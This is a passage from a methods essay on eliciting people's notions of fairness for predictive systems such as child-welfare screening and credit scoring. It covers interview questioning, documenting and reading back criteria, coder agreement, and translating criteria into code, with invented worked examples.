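The early model for combining an interview with software comes from child welfare. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. The subject was a tool that helps staff of a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. The cases were synthetic, and the model labelled each one high or low risk. Participants thought aloud on a video call for about 90 minutes and worked through four steps:

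1. They compared 14 pairs of cases without seeing the model's predictions, and said whether the two should get the same label or one should have priority. The early pairs differed in one feature and later ones in several. The researchers also asked about three general rules here: leaving a sensitive feature out, equal rates of high-risk labels, and equal error rates.
2. They looked at further pairs with the predictions showing, and pointed out any unfair treatment.
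3. They set how much each feature should count towards similarity. The software then lined up all the cases by their distance from a chosen one, and participants looked for similar cases with different predictions.
4. They chose groups, saw how well the model performed for each, and explained why any difference seemed unfair.

The distance in the third step is √(Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)²), where p and q are the two cases and wᵢ is the participant's weight for feature i. The weights let people define "similar" without having to put it into words. Hiding the predictions at first is just as valuable, because participants commit themselves before they know what the model predicts.

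The interviews also showed that a yes or no is of little use without a reason. Cheng and colleagues report that participants supported equal error rates in 66.7% of their answers, compared with 43.3% for equal rates of high-risk labels and 41.7% for leaving the feature out. But two participants agreed that nobody should make the model less accurate for one group to match another, and while one of them supported equal error rates, the other opposed them for that reason.

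Participants had also understood the questions differently, so the percentages combine answers to different questions. Some took "should a fair algorithm do this?" to mean that a model must do it to be fair. Others were judging whether developers should force a model to do it, and one parent said that balancing the rates would be "manipulating the situation". Cheng and colleagues think that a third group meant that doing it would be enough to make a model fair. Their example is someone who wanted similar rates but added that it was "also okay" if they weren't quite the same. That remark shows that equal rates weren't essential to this person, but not whether they would be enough.

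Asking three separate questions would avoid the confusion. Is a model that breaks this rule always unfair? Is a model that follows this rule fair, whatever else it does? Should developers change a model to make it follow the rule?

A follow-up question revealed another mix-up. One participant called a low-risk label unfair because the child had only one parent, who was accused of substance abuse. The researcher asked whether she was comparing the case with a similar one. She said no, she thought the model had misjudged this child's risk. That is a complaint about accuracy, which a metric that compares groups or pairs of people might miss.

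### Settling one open part at a time

Participants found the pairs with many differences hard to judge, and one parent said it might be easier if only one factor changed. Follow-up questions may also be easier to answer if each covers only one thing. A researcher who asks at once whom to compare, on what, and within what margin will get an answer to one of the three and may not know which.

The wording of each question matters as much. Willis advises against suggesting a single possibility and prefers a question that lists all the reasonable ones. Take the CHI participant who wanted foreign workers to have the same chance "regardless good credit or bad credit". This person went on to say "at the same rates as people in the native population", which settles whom to compare them with, but not whether to mix people with good and bad records. A researcher could ask about that in either of these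 ways:

| Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|
| "So you'd compare people with good records with each other, and the same for bad records?" | "Would you put everyone together, compare people with good and bad records separately, look at only one of those groups, or do something else?" |

The leading version is a sensible guess, so a participant might accept it without much thought. The neutral version also steers participants, because any list makes some answers easier to give than others, as the Zurich experiment on job coaching suggests. So it's safer to ask an open question first and offer options only if the answer can still be read in more than one way.

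For a criterion that compares groups, this order works well:

1. Ask for an example of someone who would be treated unfairly.
2. Establish which group the person wants to protect and whom to compare it with.
3. Establish which members of those groups count: all applicants, or only those with a certain record or in certain circumstances.
4. Establish what they should get equally, such as approval, a score or an interest rate.
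5. Ask how much difference is acceptable, using numbers of people instead of percentages.
6. Ask for a counterexample, and whether keeping the rule would be enough to make a bank fair.

The question about tolerance comes late because a 5-point gap among all applicants differs from a 5-point gap among good payers. The counterexample comes last because it may change any of the earlier answers. If the example already answers a later question, the researcher can skip it. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer at every step.

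Suppose a participant says that women should have the same chance of a loan as men, and the researcher asks her to describe someone who would be treated unfairly. "My sister," she says. "She paid off her car, never missed a month, and they'd still turn her down and take a man."

"You mentioned that the applicant paid off her car," says the researcher. "Does that matter here?" The participant says it does. "She's shown she pays. If a man who's paid gets the loan, a woman who's paid should get it." The researcher then asks what should happen with men and women who did not repay an earlier loan, which the participant hadn't thought about. "Suppose a bank lends to some of those men and none of those women," the researcher says. "Is that unfair, not unfair, or hard to say?" The participant says that would be stupid, but it's not what she's talking about.

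The researcher asks her about somebody who fell behind and later paid everything back. "Still paid," she says. He then asks her to imagine 100 men and 100 women who have all repaid. If the bank approves 90 of the men, what is the smallest number of women it could approve for her to still call it fair? "Eighty-five, I suppose," she says. He asks the same question about a stricter bank that approves only 40 of the men, and she says, "Thirty-five." Finally, he asks what she would think if more women than men got loans. "Then the men can complain," she says. "Same rule."

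Finally, the researcher asks whether a bank that did all this would be fair. "Not if it charged the women more interest."

Under her clarified criterion, the approval rates of women and men may differ by at most 5 percentage points among applicants who have repaid an earlier loan in full, even if late. This is equal opportunity with her own definition of a good record. Her answers to the two questions about numbers showed that she meant percentage points, because if she had meant a relative difference, her answer for the stricter bank would have been about 38. Her answer to the last question showed that the rule is a minimum requirement and that interest rates need a separate criterion.

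Some parts of this are less secure than others. She brought up repayment herself, but the researcher brought up the people who hadn't repaid, and she said she had never considered them. He might return to them later with a different case to see whether she says the same. Neither of them noticed that the criterion leaves out women who have never borrowed.

### How much help to give

The credit studies differed in how much researchers could help participants. In the CHI study, Luo and colleagues let the researcher ask people to elaborate but not guide them about fairness. In the February study, Luo and colleagues also let researchers help structure ideas that the prototype could not express, and participants then confirmed the structured ideas.

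The CHI rule keeps the researcher's opinions out, but participants still saw arguments for each metric on the screen. The rule can also leave a definition unfinished, as with the single 40% threshold for two metrics. The February approach produced criteria that a computer could run, which most people could not have written alone, but it relied more on the researcher's interpretation. Participants confirmed the results, but confirmation can be weak evidence of agreement, as with the man who said "Mmhm".

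The February approach seems better if the aim is a working metric, as long as the researcher helps only with the form of a criterion and the participant decides its content. The researcher can do the arithmetic, write the formula and describe what a rule would do to particular applicants, but the participant decides whether past repayment should count. Help with form can still affect content, because the choice of which applicants to describe has some influence on what the participant notices. Describing one case in favour of each reading would reduce this influence.

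Interviewing each of the German respondents for 90 minutes would have taken more than 5,500 hours, so researchers may want a language model to ask the questions. They would first need to check whether it asks too many. The language models that mistook complicated software requirements for ambiguous ones would, as interviewers, keep questioning answers that were already clear, and participants might start to revise those answers. Researchers could test for this by coding a model's probes as Garas and colleagues coded those of human interviewers. They could also count how often the final criterion contains a condition that the model mentioned before the participant did.

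### Whether questioning finds a notion or forms one

Questions may sometimes help create a participant's notion of fairness, although so far we have mostly assumed that participants already have one and that good questions bring it out.

Cheng and colleagues speculate that participants' preconceived notions of fairness shaped all their answers. When asked about one rule for five different features, such as the child's age and the family's race, participants gave the same answer for an average of 4.4 of the five. They also reasoned in similar ways about single cases and whole groups.

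Consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Someone who hears the same question five times in a row may repeat an answer out of habit. One participant rejected equal rates of high-risk labels across ages "because the cases that I looked at, I selected the lower-age children". Although she may have held that view for years, she was deriving a general rule from choices she had made earlier in the session, and different cases might have led her to a different rule.

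The February study gives more support to the idea that people form their notions of fairness along the way. Luo and colleagues write that these notions "emerge" as people relate fairness to the model's features, and describe participants moving back and forth between features, possible biases and groups to protect. One participant wanted decisions to rest on savings and salary and not on gender, telephone or purpose, then added that some age groups carry a higher risk, so a little bias there was understandable. If a researcher asked whether the model should use age, the participant would probably answer, but might form that view only in response to the question.

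The contrast with the German survey also suggests that the material people are given affects their answers. People who had studied a model's features and weights wrote rules about them, while people who had read a story about a program and an employee wrote about humans and machines. The countries, questions and subjects differed too, so this is only weak evidence. Researchers would have to vary the material within one study to find out how much it matters.

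A fairness notion that a participant forms during questioning can still be valuable. People develop considered views by meeting cases they hadn't thought of, and few have ever had to decide how many creditworthy women a bank may refuse. It is reasonable to treat a condition as the participant's own if she adopts it after comparing two cases, can say why, and applies it to a third case without help. But if the condition first appeared in the researcher's question and she only agreed to it, it is still the researcher's idea.

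## What to write down, and how to confirm it

The record has to show which parts of a criterion came from the participant and which from the researcher, because this is easy to forget after a session. Someone who wasn't there should be able to use the record to find the participant's words, see what the researcher added, and recompute the result.

### What the credit studies kept

Both credit studies recorded audio and the screen, but they differed in how they preserved criteria their software could not express. For the CHI study's custom metrics, Luo and colleagues worked from the researcher's and participants' notes. In the February study, the prototype logged the criteria it supported. For the rest, Luo and colleagues relied on participants' handwritten notes and on screen recordings of the researchers writing code.

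These records are useful for different questions:

| Record | What a reader can learn from it | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The person's words, and who first mentioned a condition | What "this one" on the screen refers to |
| Screen recording | What the person was looking at, and the order of their choices | Why they made those choices |
| Handwritten notes | How the person set out the idea before anyone coded it | What they think about cases the notes leave out |
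| Tool log | The exact features, groups and threshold | Whether the person meant what they entered |
| Researcher's code | What the computer calculated | Whether anyone asked for that calculation |

The CHI researchers used the screen recordings to work out what participants meant by unclear remarks. The same recordings could show whether the model's score was visible when someone chose a threshold.

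Transcripts need some caution. The CHI team lightly cleaned theirs for readability, and the February team corrected speech recognition output by hand. Small changes in wording hardly matter for general themes, but the meaning of a criterion can depend on a single "or" or "at least". If each quotation includes its time in the recording, readers can check it.

Researchers also record much more than they publish. The CHI team took notes on how participants intended to apply their custom metrics, but the published table doesn't show whether someone who combined two metrics wanted to require both, give each a weight, or prioritize one over the other.

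Two quotations in the February paper also have conflicting labels. In the main text, the remark about being rejected as an immigrant belongs to participant 12, and the one about the telephone and credit history belongs to participant 4. In the appendix, the labels are swapped. This doesn't affect the general findings, but anyone trying to match people's words to their criteria couldn't tell who said which.

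### One year or 24 months?

Another discrepancy in the February paper affects a calculation. Participant 7 wanted the model to give foreign workers and others an equal chance among people with bad records and short loans. According to the text, a short loan is one "within one year". The printed formula, slightly shortened, is:

P(Predicted good ∣ Bad record, Duration 0–24, Foreign worker) = P(Predicted good ∣ Bad record, Duration 0–24, Not a foreign worker)

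The paper's list of features gives duration in months, so the formula covers loans of up to two years.

The paper doesn't show which version is right. The participant may have said "a year" and somebody entered the wrong number, or he may have said "two years" and the text is wrong. He may also have changed his mind, or picked the nearest range if the prototype offered only a few.

The difference can change the verdict on a model. Suppose that all of these invented applicants have bad records:

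| Length of loan | Foreign workers approved | Others approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0 |
| 13 to 24 months | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 30 |
| All loans up to 24 months | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 15 |

With a threshold of 10 points, the model passes if the criterion covers one year and fails if it covers two.

The researchers' log or code should show which range the computer used, and the audio should show what the participant said. If the two disagreed, only he could say which range he meant. The researchers could have settled this during the session by asking him whether the rule covered somebody with an 18-month loan.

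Even with the right duration, a reader could not recompute the result, because the paper gives no threshold for this criterion. The label P7_3 does not identify the criterion either. The 3 is the total number of criteria the participant created, so his other two would have the same label.

When the dataset had nobody in a subgroup that a participant had defined, the researchers generated artificial applicants with patterns like those in the real data. Participant 7's criterion might well need them, because the usual edition of the data labels fewer than 5% of borrowers as non-foreign, and only some of those have bad records and short loans. A new batch could produce a different result, so researchers should keep the batch they used.

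### A form for one criterion

This form records the criterion of the invented participant in the previous section, who wanted women to have the same chance of a loan as men and gave her sister as an example:

| Field | Entry | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "If a man who's paid gets the loan, a woman who's paid should get it." | Participant |
| Purpose | To stop banks from turning down women who have shown that they repay | Researcher, summarizing her example |
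| People compared | Women and men | Participant |
| Conditions | The applicant has repaid an earlier loan in full, even if late | Participant; the researcher asked about late payment |
| Outcome | Approval of the loan | Participant |
| Formula | P(Approved ∣ Woman, Repaid) and P(Approved ∣ Man, Repaid) differ by no more than 0.05 | Researcher |
| Threshold and unit | 5 percentage points, in either direction; exactly 5 passes | Participant gave the numbers, researcher named the unit |
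| Data needed | Gender, the model's decision, and whether the applicant has ever repaid a loan in full | Researcher |
| Examples accepted | Of 100 men and 100 women who have repaid, a bank approves 90 men and 85 women, or 40 men and 35 women | Researcher gave the numbers of men, participant the numbers of women |
| Examples rejected | A bank refuses her sister, who has repaid, and approves a man | Participant |
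| Open questions | What about women who have never borrowed? Is one refusal like her sister's unfair even if the rates are close? Which criterion should cover interest rates? | Participant raised interest rates, researcher the rest |
| Version and date | Version 1, 4 May 2026, before read-back | Researcher |

The last column shows how much the researcher contributed. He raised late payment, supplied half of each numerical example and wrote the formula. None of this makes the criterion wrong, but he should check these parts with her first.

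Writing down the examples exposes a problem that someone with only the formula would have no reason to notice. The formula compares approval rates, but the participant originally complained about one woman and one man. A bank that approves 90 of the men and 85 of the women meets the threshold, but the participant's sister could be one of the 15 women it refuses.

Recording the purpose helps when somebody wants to apply the criterion elsewhere. According to *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), engineers who build recommender systems at large technology companies had trouble adapting fairness metrics that their organizations had developed earlier. Another bank with no record of past loans, for example, couldn't use this formula. If it knew the purpose, though, it could look for other evidence of repayment, such as rent payments, and ask the participant whether that evidence is acceptable.

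The entry on data also shows that the German Credit dataset is unsuitable for this criterion. Besides its problem with gender, the dataset may count borrowers who paid late but in full as bad.

If the participant later decides that first-time borrowers should count, the researcher should write a second version, note the reason for the change, and keep the original. Researchers should also keep statements that fit none of the fields, like those the CHI team left out of its analysis.

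### Reading the record back

Read-back means repeating the recorded definition to the person so they can confirm or correct it. The February participants could review finished criteria on screen as well as with the researcher. Luo and colleagues describe no final confirmation for the CHI study.

A researcher could read the invented participant's criterion back to her in three ways:

1. In words: "You said that if a man who's paid gets the loan, a woman who's paid should get it. What have I missed?"
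2. As a formula in plain language: "Take all the men who have repaid a loan and find the share that the bank approves. Do the same for the women. The bank fails if the shares differ by more than 5 in every 100."
3. With a case: "A bank approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Among people who have repaid a loan, it approves 45 of 50 men and 36 of 40 women. Is it fair?"

The participant can check the words for anything the researcher misheard or left out, and the plain formula for conditions she never intended. The case tests whether she accepts the rule's results. This bank approves 90% of the men who have repaid and 90% of the women who have, so it meets her criterion, but its overall approval rates for men and women are 10 points apart. If she calls that unfair, the formula is wrong or incomplete.

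A case is most useful when two plausible readings lead to different verdicts. A bank that treats men and women identically in every respect would be a poor choice, because it would pass under almost any reading. The researcher should ask for the participant's verdict before revealing the formula's result.

Plain language matters for people at work too. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) studied hiring at a manufacturer and a university school. They interviewed three members of staff and diagrammed how each organization hires people. They sent the staff a written description instead of the diagram, with specific questions about anything uncertain, and began their analysis only after making corrections and getting confirmation. They later asked whether each fairness risk they had identified was realistic or exaggerated, and whether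 they had missed any. These are good questions for read-back because they make it easy for people to criticize.

The staff could check the description against a hiring process they knew well. But a participant who formed her view of fairness an hour ago has less to check the record against, so her confirmation is weaker evidence that the record is accurate.

It also helps to have the participant explain the rule back, but the researcher must check that the explanation includes who counts, what they should get, and how large a difference is acceptable. Verheyden and colleagues didn't require this much detail when they asked people to explain two of their dashboard's metrics in their own words. They gave half a mark for mentioning that these were fairness metrics and another half for mentioning that they indicated overall bias or fairness, so someone could earn both half marks without describing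 what either metric compares.

A person's agreement does not prove that the record is right. She may defer to the researcher, who seems to be the expert, or she may want to go home after an hour and a half. She may also not understand the formula.

The researcher can make deference less likely by offering two versions, one of them altered, and asking which is hers. The altered version could compare all applicants instead of only those who have repaid. A person who only wants to please the researcher then has to guess which answer he wants. A colleague who doesn't know which version is the original could ask the question, preferably a few days later.

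Researchers should also report how often participants correct the notes. The February paper does not give this figure for its 47 criteria. If nobody corrected anything, that would more likely be because participants were being polite than because the notes were perfect.

### Codebooks and agreement between coders

Researchers usually analyze interviews with a codebook, a list of themes with a description and an example of each. Coders read the transcripts and mark the passages that belong to each theme. In the February study, three researchers drew up the codebook, and two of them applied it independently to all 18 transcripts. The team resolved disagreements at weekly meetings and finished the codebook after four rounds, while the CHI team took five.

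Neither paper gives a coefficient of agreement between coders. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each apply a theme to 20 of 100 passages and agree on 88. If each had marked 20 passages at random, they would have agreed on 68 on average, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

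Coders can reasonably settle on themes by discussing their disagreements, but without a measure of the coders' agreement before the discussion, a reader can't tell how clear the themes were. Some themes in the CHI codebook look unclear. The description of "Intention matters" is about AI decisions that inadvertently incorporate bias, "particularly in contexts such as residency", but the example is about a borrower's intentions and the length of a loan. A coder who followed the description would mark different passages from one who followed the theme's name.

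Even perfect agreement between coders about themes would not show that a formula is right. In the February study, nine people expressed the theme "Features that should not be used". The theme fairly summarizes what they had in common, but nobody could build a metric from it without knowing which features each person meant. Two coders could also agree that participant 7 had created a new outcome metric without noticing whether the participant meant one year or two.

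Luo and colleagues counted how the February participants defined fairness in two places, once from the transcripts and once from the final criteria. The counts differ:

| How people defined fairness | People, from the transcripts | People, from the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A listed metric as it stands | 9 | 8 |
| Listed metrics combined | 7 | 6 |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| New procedural metric | 10 | 12 |

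The paper doesn't explain the differences. Some people may have discussed an idea and then dropped it, while others may have set up rules in the prototype without saying much. Both counts could be right, but only the criteria show what each person finally asked for.

To check a single definition, two researchers could each write a formula from the participant's words without seeing the other's, then run both on the same data. If the results differ, the researchers should ask the participant about the difference. They can reasonably agree on what to call a theme, but a compromise between them would not establish what she meant.

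### Templates and standards

Organizations rarely seem to keep such detailed records. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, of whom only four mentioned documents, logs or similar records of fairness, and eight had no formal metrics or only ad hoc checks. Published definitions are often general too. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which covers material published outside academic journals, found 18 passages defining fairness in contextual, ethical or normative terms, and only eight using statistical criteria. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* points out that companies have standard ways to document and approve code changes, but little similar support for documenting how they assess fairness.

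Broccia and colleagues recently tried out their method on 12 academics in two focus groups. The academics recommended that analysts state each time what they mean by fairness and distinguish unwanted bias from differences that are intended or justified. The method also requires a record of the justified differences, even though these need no correction. Such a record is useful for fairness criteria too. For example, the invented participant accepts that a bank may refuse people who have not repaid a loan. Unless the researcher writes that down, a later reader can't tell whether she accepted it or was never asked.

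*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) recommends documenting why designers prioritized some harms over others, and checking their assumptions with affected communities. The form's columns for purpose and authorship would help with both, though a bank would still have to explain why it chose one participant's criterion over another's.

Templates can make a missing detail easier to spot. Ramadan and colleagues plan to adapt MASTER, a system for writing software requirements in which fixed text surrounds blanks. A glossary and a map of related concepts would help engineers fill in the blanks, and software would then turn the result into machine-readable rules. They have not yet built this, but a simple template for comparing groups might read:

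Among *applicants who count*, *group* and *comparison group* must receive *outcome* at rates that differ by at most *number and unit*.

With this template, the researcher in the example would have to write "5 percentage points" instead of "5%". But many criteria in the credit studies would not fit it, such as a rule that savings should outweigh credit history, or a wish to give business loans priority over loans for televisions. A researcher who starts with the template might force one of these into the blanks or leave it out, so it's safer to record the person's words first.

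The test needs to be recorded as well as the criterion, because the result can depend on how the model is tested. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) tested a language model with descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women. Stereotyped keywords appeared in more than 5% of its answers for all four groups when it continued a story, but did not exceed 5% for any group when it wrote a human resources memo. An auditor could honestly report either result. Vladimirova and colleagues therefore propose "Fairness Cards", on which evaluators report their prompts, settings, metrics and treatment of refusals. For a credit model, the equivalent record would list the model version, the test data and any artificial applicants.

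IEEE 7003-2024 is a current standard on algorithmic bias from the engineering association IEEE (2024). Its summary lists criteria for selecting the data used to check for bias, guidelines on where an algorithm is valid, and suggestions for preventing users from misinterpreting its output. IEEE says the standard centres on a "Bias Profile". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sells help with these profiles and also offers to identify stakeholders and document considerations about bias. These descriptions suggest that an organization following the standard would keep some record of its decisions about bias. They don't mention recording what affected people said fairness meant, or who turned their words into a formula, so an organization that wants this information should add it to the profile.

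## Turning the recorded definition into a calculation

With a complete record, a programmer can turn a criterion that compares groups into code in five steps: choose the population, form the groups, compute each group's rate, compare the rates and apply the threshold. For the invented participant who gave her sister as an example, the population is everyone who has repaid an earlier loan in full, and the groups are women and men. In the programming language Python, the whole calculation takes seven lines:

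```
repaid = applicants[applicants.ever_repaid == True]
women = repaid[repaid.gender == "woman"]
men = repaid[repaid.gender == "man"]
rate_women = women.approved.mean()
rate_men = men.approved.mean()
gap = abs(rate_women - rate_men)
fair = gap <= 0.05
```

This code gives the wrong answer for both of the examples she accepted, although it appears to match her record. She said that a bank could approve 90 of 100 men and 85 of 100 women. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so Python calculates 0.90 − 0.85 as slightly more than 0.05 and the code classifies the bank as unfair. The same happens with 40 men and 35 women. Rounding the gap to six decimal places before the comparison fixes this. Few real banks will have a gap exactly at the limit, but a programmer who runs the form's examples first will catch mistakes like this one.

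The calculation can also go wrong when people are missing from the data. If no women in the data have repaid a loan, the approval rate among women who repaid is zero divided by zero. Python stores this as "not a number", and any comparison with that value is false, so the code above would label the bank unfair. If the programmer had written the last line as `unfair = gap > 0.05`, the same data would lead the code to label it fair. Applicants whose gender is blank drop out of both groups without warning. It's safer for the code to stop and report that it can't calculate a result.

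A programmer who copies a published formula still has to make such choices. In the CHI study, Luo and colleagues write each group metric as the protected group's rate minus everyone else's, and equalized odds as the larger of two such differences. Suppose a model approves good payers in the protected group 20 percentage points less often than other good payers, and bad payers in that group 1 point more often. The differences are −20 and 1, so a literal calculation gives 1 and makes the model look nearly perfect. A programmer who takes absolute values before comparing the differences gets 20.

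### The February prototype's four modules

The February prototype let participants do much of this work without code. Six people with no background in AI first tried out sketches of it in a workshop. In response, Luo and colleagues split the task into smaller steps on several screens and let people name and edit their criteria. In the finished version, participants could set the following in each of the four modules:

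| Module | What the participant sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing metrics | One or more features, the groups to protect, one of the eight listed metrics, and a threshold | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Combinations | Any number of listed metrics, joined by AND, OR, an order of priority, or weights from 0 to 1 | Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender |
| New outcome metrics | The probability of a prediction or a record, with conditions on the record and on features | Approval rate of foreign workers with good records and past delays |
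| New procedural metrics | Cards with rules about how much features count, or requiring the same process for everyone | Credit history must outweigh purpose |

Participant 6 made this combined criterion:

(1/N) Σ 1{p(X, female) = p(X, male)} ∧ P(Predicted good ∣ Female) = P(Predicted good ∣ Male)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and it should join two statements that are each true or false. The demographic parity part is such a statement, but the counterfactual fairness part is a number, the share of unchanged labels. A programmer has to turn that number into a true-or-false statement by requiring the share to be 1, or close enough to 1.

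The same participant said she would like to put one threshold "down at zero". If the prototype required the deviation to be below the threshold, as the paper's appendix indicates, even a perfect model would fail her test, because zero is not less than zero.

One participant used the module for new outcome metrics to define this probability:

P(Predicted good ∣ Good record, Foreign worker, Past delay in repaying)

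To become a criterion, this rate needs either a minimum or a second group to compare with. The obvious second group is non-foreign workers with good records and past delays, but a test set of 200 might contain none of them, because the usual edition of the data labels so few borrowers as non-foreign that the set would include about ten at most.

Participant 16's procedural criterion, which earlier served as an example of a more elaborate rule, looks like this:

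1{(ω_Credit history ≠ 0) ∧ (ω_Savings ≠ 0) ∧ (ω_Gender = 0) ∧ (ω_Age = 0) ∧ (ω_Credit history > ω_f for every other feature f)}

Here ω is the weight that the model gives a feature. The whole expression equals 1 if all five rules hold and 0 otherwise.

### Testing rules about weights

Ordinary methods of training a logistic regression model almost never leave a weight at exactly zero. A model that receives gender will nearly always fail the rule "gender = 0", and one that receives savings will nearly always satisfy "savings ≠ 0", even if the weight is too small to affect anyone. Both rules become meaningful if weights below some small size count as zero, but somebody has to choose that size.

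The sign of a weight also matters, because a positive weight pushes towards approval and a negative one towards refusal. In the prototype, the card for a feature that must contribute required a weight above zero, while participant 16's formula accepts any weight other than zero. A model that gave savings a negative weight would satisfy the formula but not the card. Another example in the paper sets the importance of age to zero or lower. Taken literally, this would allow a large negative weight on age, which would count heavily against older applicants.

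These choices can change the result for participant 16's criterion. In this invented model, the last column treats weights smaller than 0.05 as zero and ignores minus signs:

| Rule | Weight in the model | As printed | With tolerance, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history counts | 0.50 | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Savings count | 0.30 | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Gender doesn't count | 0.01 | Broken | Obeyed |
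| Age doesn't count | −0.02 | Broken | Obeyed |
| Credit history outweighs all other features | 0.50, against −0.70 for length of loan | Obeyed | Broken |
| Share of rules obeyed | | 60% | 80% |

The formula requires every rule to hold, so it gives 0 under either reading. But the prototype's score, the share of rules obeyed, is 60% under one reading and 80% under the other. With a threshold of 25%, the model would fail at 60% and pass at 80%.

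The share also depends on how somebody counts the rules. The prototype's card for relative importance compares one feature with another, so "credit history outweighs all other features" could count as one rule or 19. A model that breaks only the rule about gender would satisfy four of five rules (80%) or 22 of 23 (96%). If the threshold for broken rules is 10%, the model fails on the first count and passes on the second, even though the model and the participant's wishes are the same.

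The result of comparing weights also depends on the units, just as the distance between applicants did. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to an applicant's score for every year of age and subtracts 0.0001 for every mark borrowed. Age has the larger weight. If the loan is measured in thousands of marks instead, the model subtracts 0.1 per thousand, so the loan has the larger weight even though every decision stays the same.

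A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies among applicants. If that is 11 years for age and 2,800 marks for loans, the adjusted weights are 0.22 and 0.28, so loan size counts for slightly more. This is a sensible default, but it makes the answer depend on who applies. At a bank where all loans are similar in size, age would count for more. The programmer also has to decide how to treat features with categories, such as credit history, because a model may give each category its own weight. The programmer could use the largest of these weights, their average, or the difference between the weights of the best and worst categories.

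Rules that exclude a feature are easier to check. Participant 11 wanted gender, foreign worker status and the telephone left out of training, and anyone can check this against the list of features. But the list may not cover the whole system. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank where one AI component uses nationality and place of birth to assess the risk of money laundering, as the law permits. It passes a risk score to a second component, which sets people's credit. The second component would pass a check for nationality because nationality is not among its features, although the risk score may carry much of the same information.

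### Small and empty groups

Luo and colleagues used a Gaussian copula to generate artificial applicants for empty subgroups. This statistical method models how each feature varies and how strongly features are related, then generates new applicants that follow those patterns. The artificial applicants let every participant see a result during the session, which is a reasonable aim in an interview.

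However, the results are poor evidence about a real model. The method estimates what the missing people are like from data on everyone else, so it can't reproduce anything distinctive about them. A metric such as equal opportunity also requires an artificial repayment record for each artificial applicant, so the result depends on an assumption about who repays. Generating 1,000 people instead of ten makes the figure steadier but adds no information about the group.

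Small groups of real people give uncertain results too. If a model approves 34 of 40 women, or 85%, a 95% confidence interval for its true approval rate for women runs from about 71% to 93%. When approval rates are near 90%, each group needs about 280 people for a margin of error of 5 points on the gap between groups, and about 6,900 for a margin of 1 point. Many participants in the CHI study set thresholds of 5% or less, and a test set of 200 is too small to check those reliably.

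*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to report such results. Its software monitors a sequence of decisions, such as a bank's loans, and updates an estimated range for the true gap after each one. The range narrows as decisions accumulate. With a limit of 5 points, a bank would pass if the whole range were below 5 and fail if the whole range were above it. If the range ran from 2 to 9, there would not yet be enough data to decide.

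They provide two kinds of range. The first has, say, a 95% chance of containing the metric's true value at any given moment. If a bank checks it every day for years, it will probably be wrong on some days, and a critic could pick out the worst one. The second is wider but has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment, including in future, so it's the better choice for a bank that checks its model continuously. Both assume that the process behind the decisions stays the same, so a bank that retrains its model should start counting again.

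### The same percentage on different metrics

A threshold of 5% means different things for different metrics. For counterfactual fairness, it means that one applicant in 20 would get a different label if a feature changed. For demographic parity, it means that the model approves five more people per hundred in one group than in the other.

Luo and colleagues suggest putting all metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 on which lower is better, so that a consistency of at least 0.9 becomes a deviation of at most 0.1. This prevents confusion about direction, but it doesn't make the thresholds equally strict. Suppose a bank refuses 5% of applicants by lottery. On average, 5% of an approved applicant's neighbours are refused, a discrepancy of 0.05, and 95% of a refused applicant's neighbours are approved, a discrepancy of 0.95. The average deviation is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The lottery would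 therefore usually pass a 10% threshold for consistency, even though its decisions don't depend on whether applicants are similar. If the bank refused half its applicants by lottery, the average deviation would be 50%.

Luo and colleagues point out that some custom metrics have no upper limit. "Social burden", which Henzinger and colleagues monitor, also has no upper limit. A college announces the grade it requires, and students can pay for private tuition to reach it. The metric is the average amount that qualified students spend, and the ideal is zero. If they spend 400 euros each, a threshold of 10% means nothing until somebody decides what it is 10% of. A researcher could choose a reference amount, such as a month's family income, but that choice would determine whether the result counts as fair. It's simpler to ask participants for a threshold in euros.

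### Combining metrics

Suppose that a participant cares about equal opportunity and demographic parity and sets a limit of 5% for both. A model has a gap of 2% on equal opportunity and 8% on demographic parity. The verdict depends on how the participant wants to combine them:

| Way of combining | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 8 is above the limit | Fails |
| OR | 2 is within the limit | Passes |
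| Equal weights | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 | Passes, just |
| More weight on demographic parity | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 | Fails |
| Priority, with the other metric as a fallback | One of the two is within the limit | Passes |

The equal average lands exactly on the limit, so it would fail under the prototype's "less than" rule.

An average lets a good result on one metric make up for a bad result on another. Someone who objects to an 8% gap in approval rates may not care that good payers do almost equally well across groups. Requiring a good result on both metrics preserves that objection, but the requirement becomes harder to meet with every metric a participant adds.

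In the prototype, a priority order applies one metric and turns to the next only if the first cannot be met. If "cannot be met" means that the model being tested doesn't meet it, then a model passes by meeting either metric, as with OR, and the order makes no difference. The order matters when a bank is choosing between models, such as the one above and another with gaps of 5% on both metrics. Only the other model passes under AND, and an equally weighted average gives both the same score. With a priority order, the bank would choose the original model if it ranked equal opportunity first and the other if it ranked demographic parity first.

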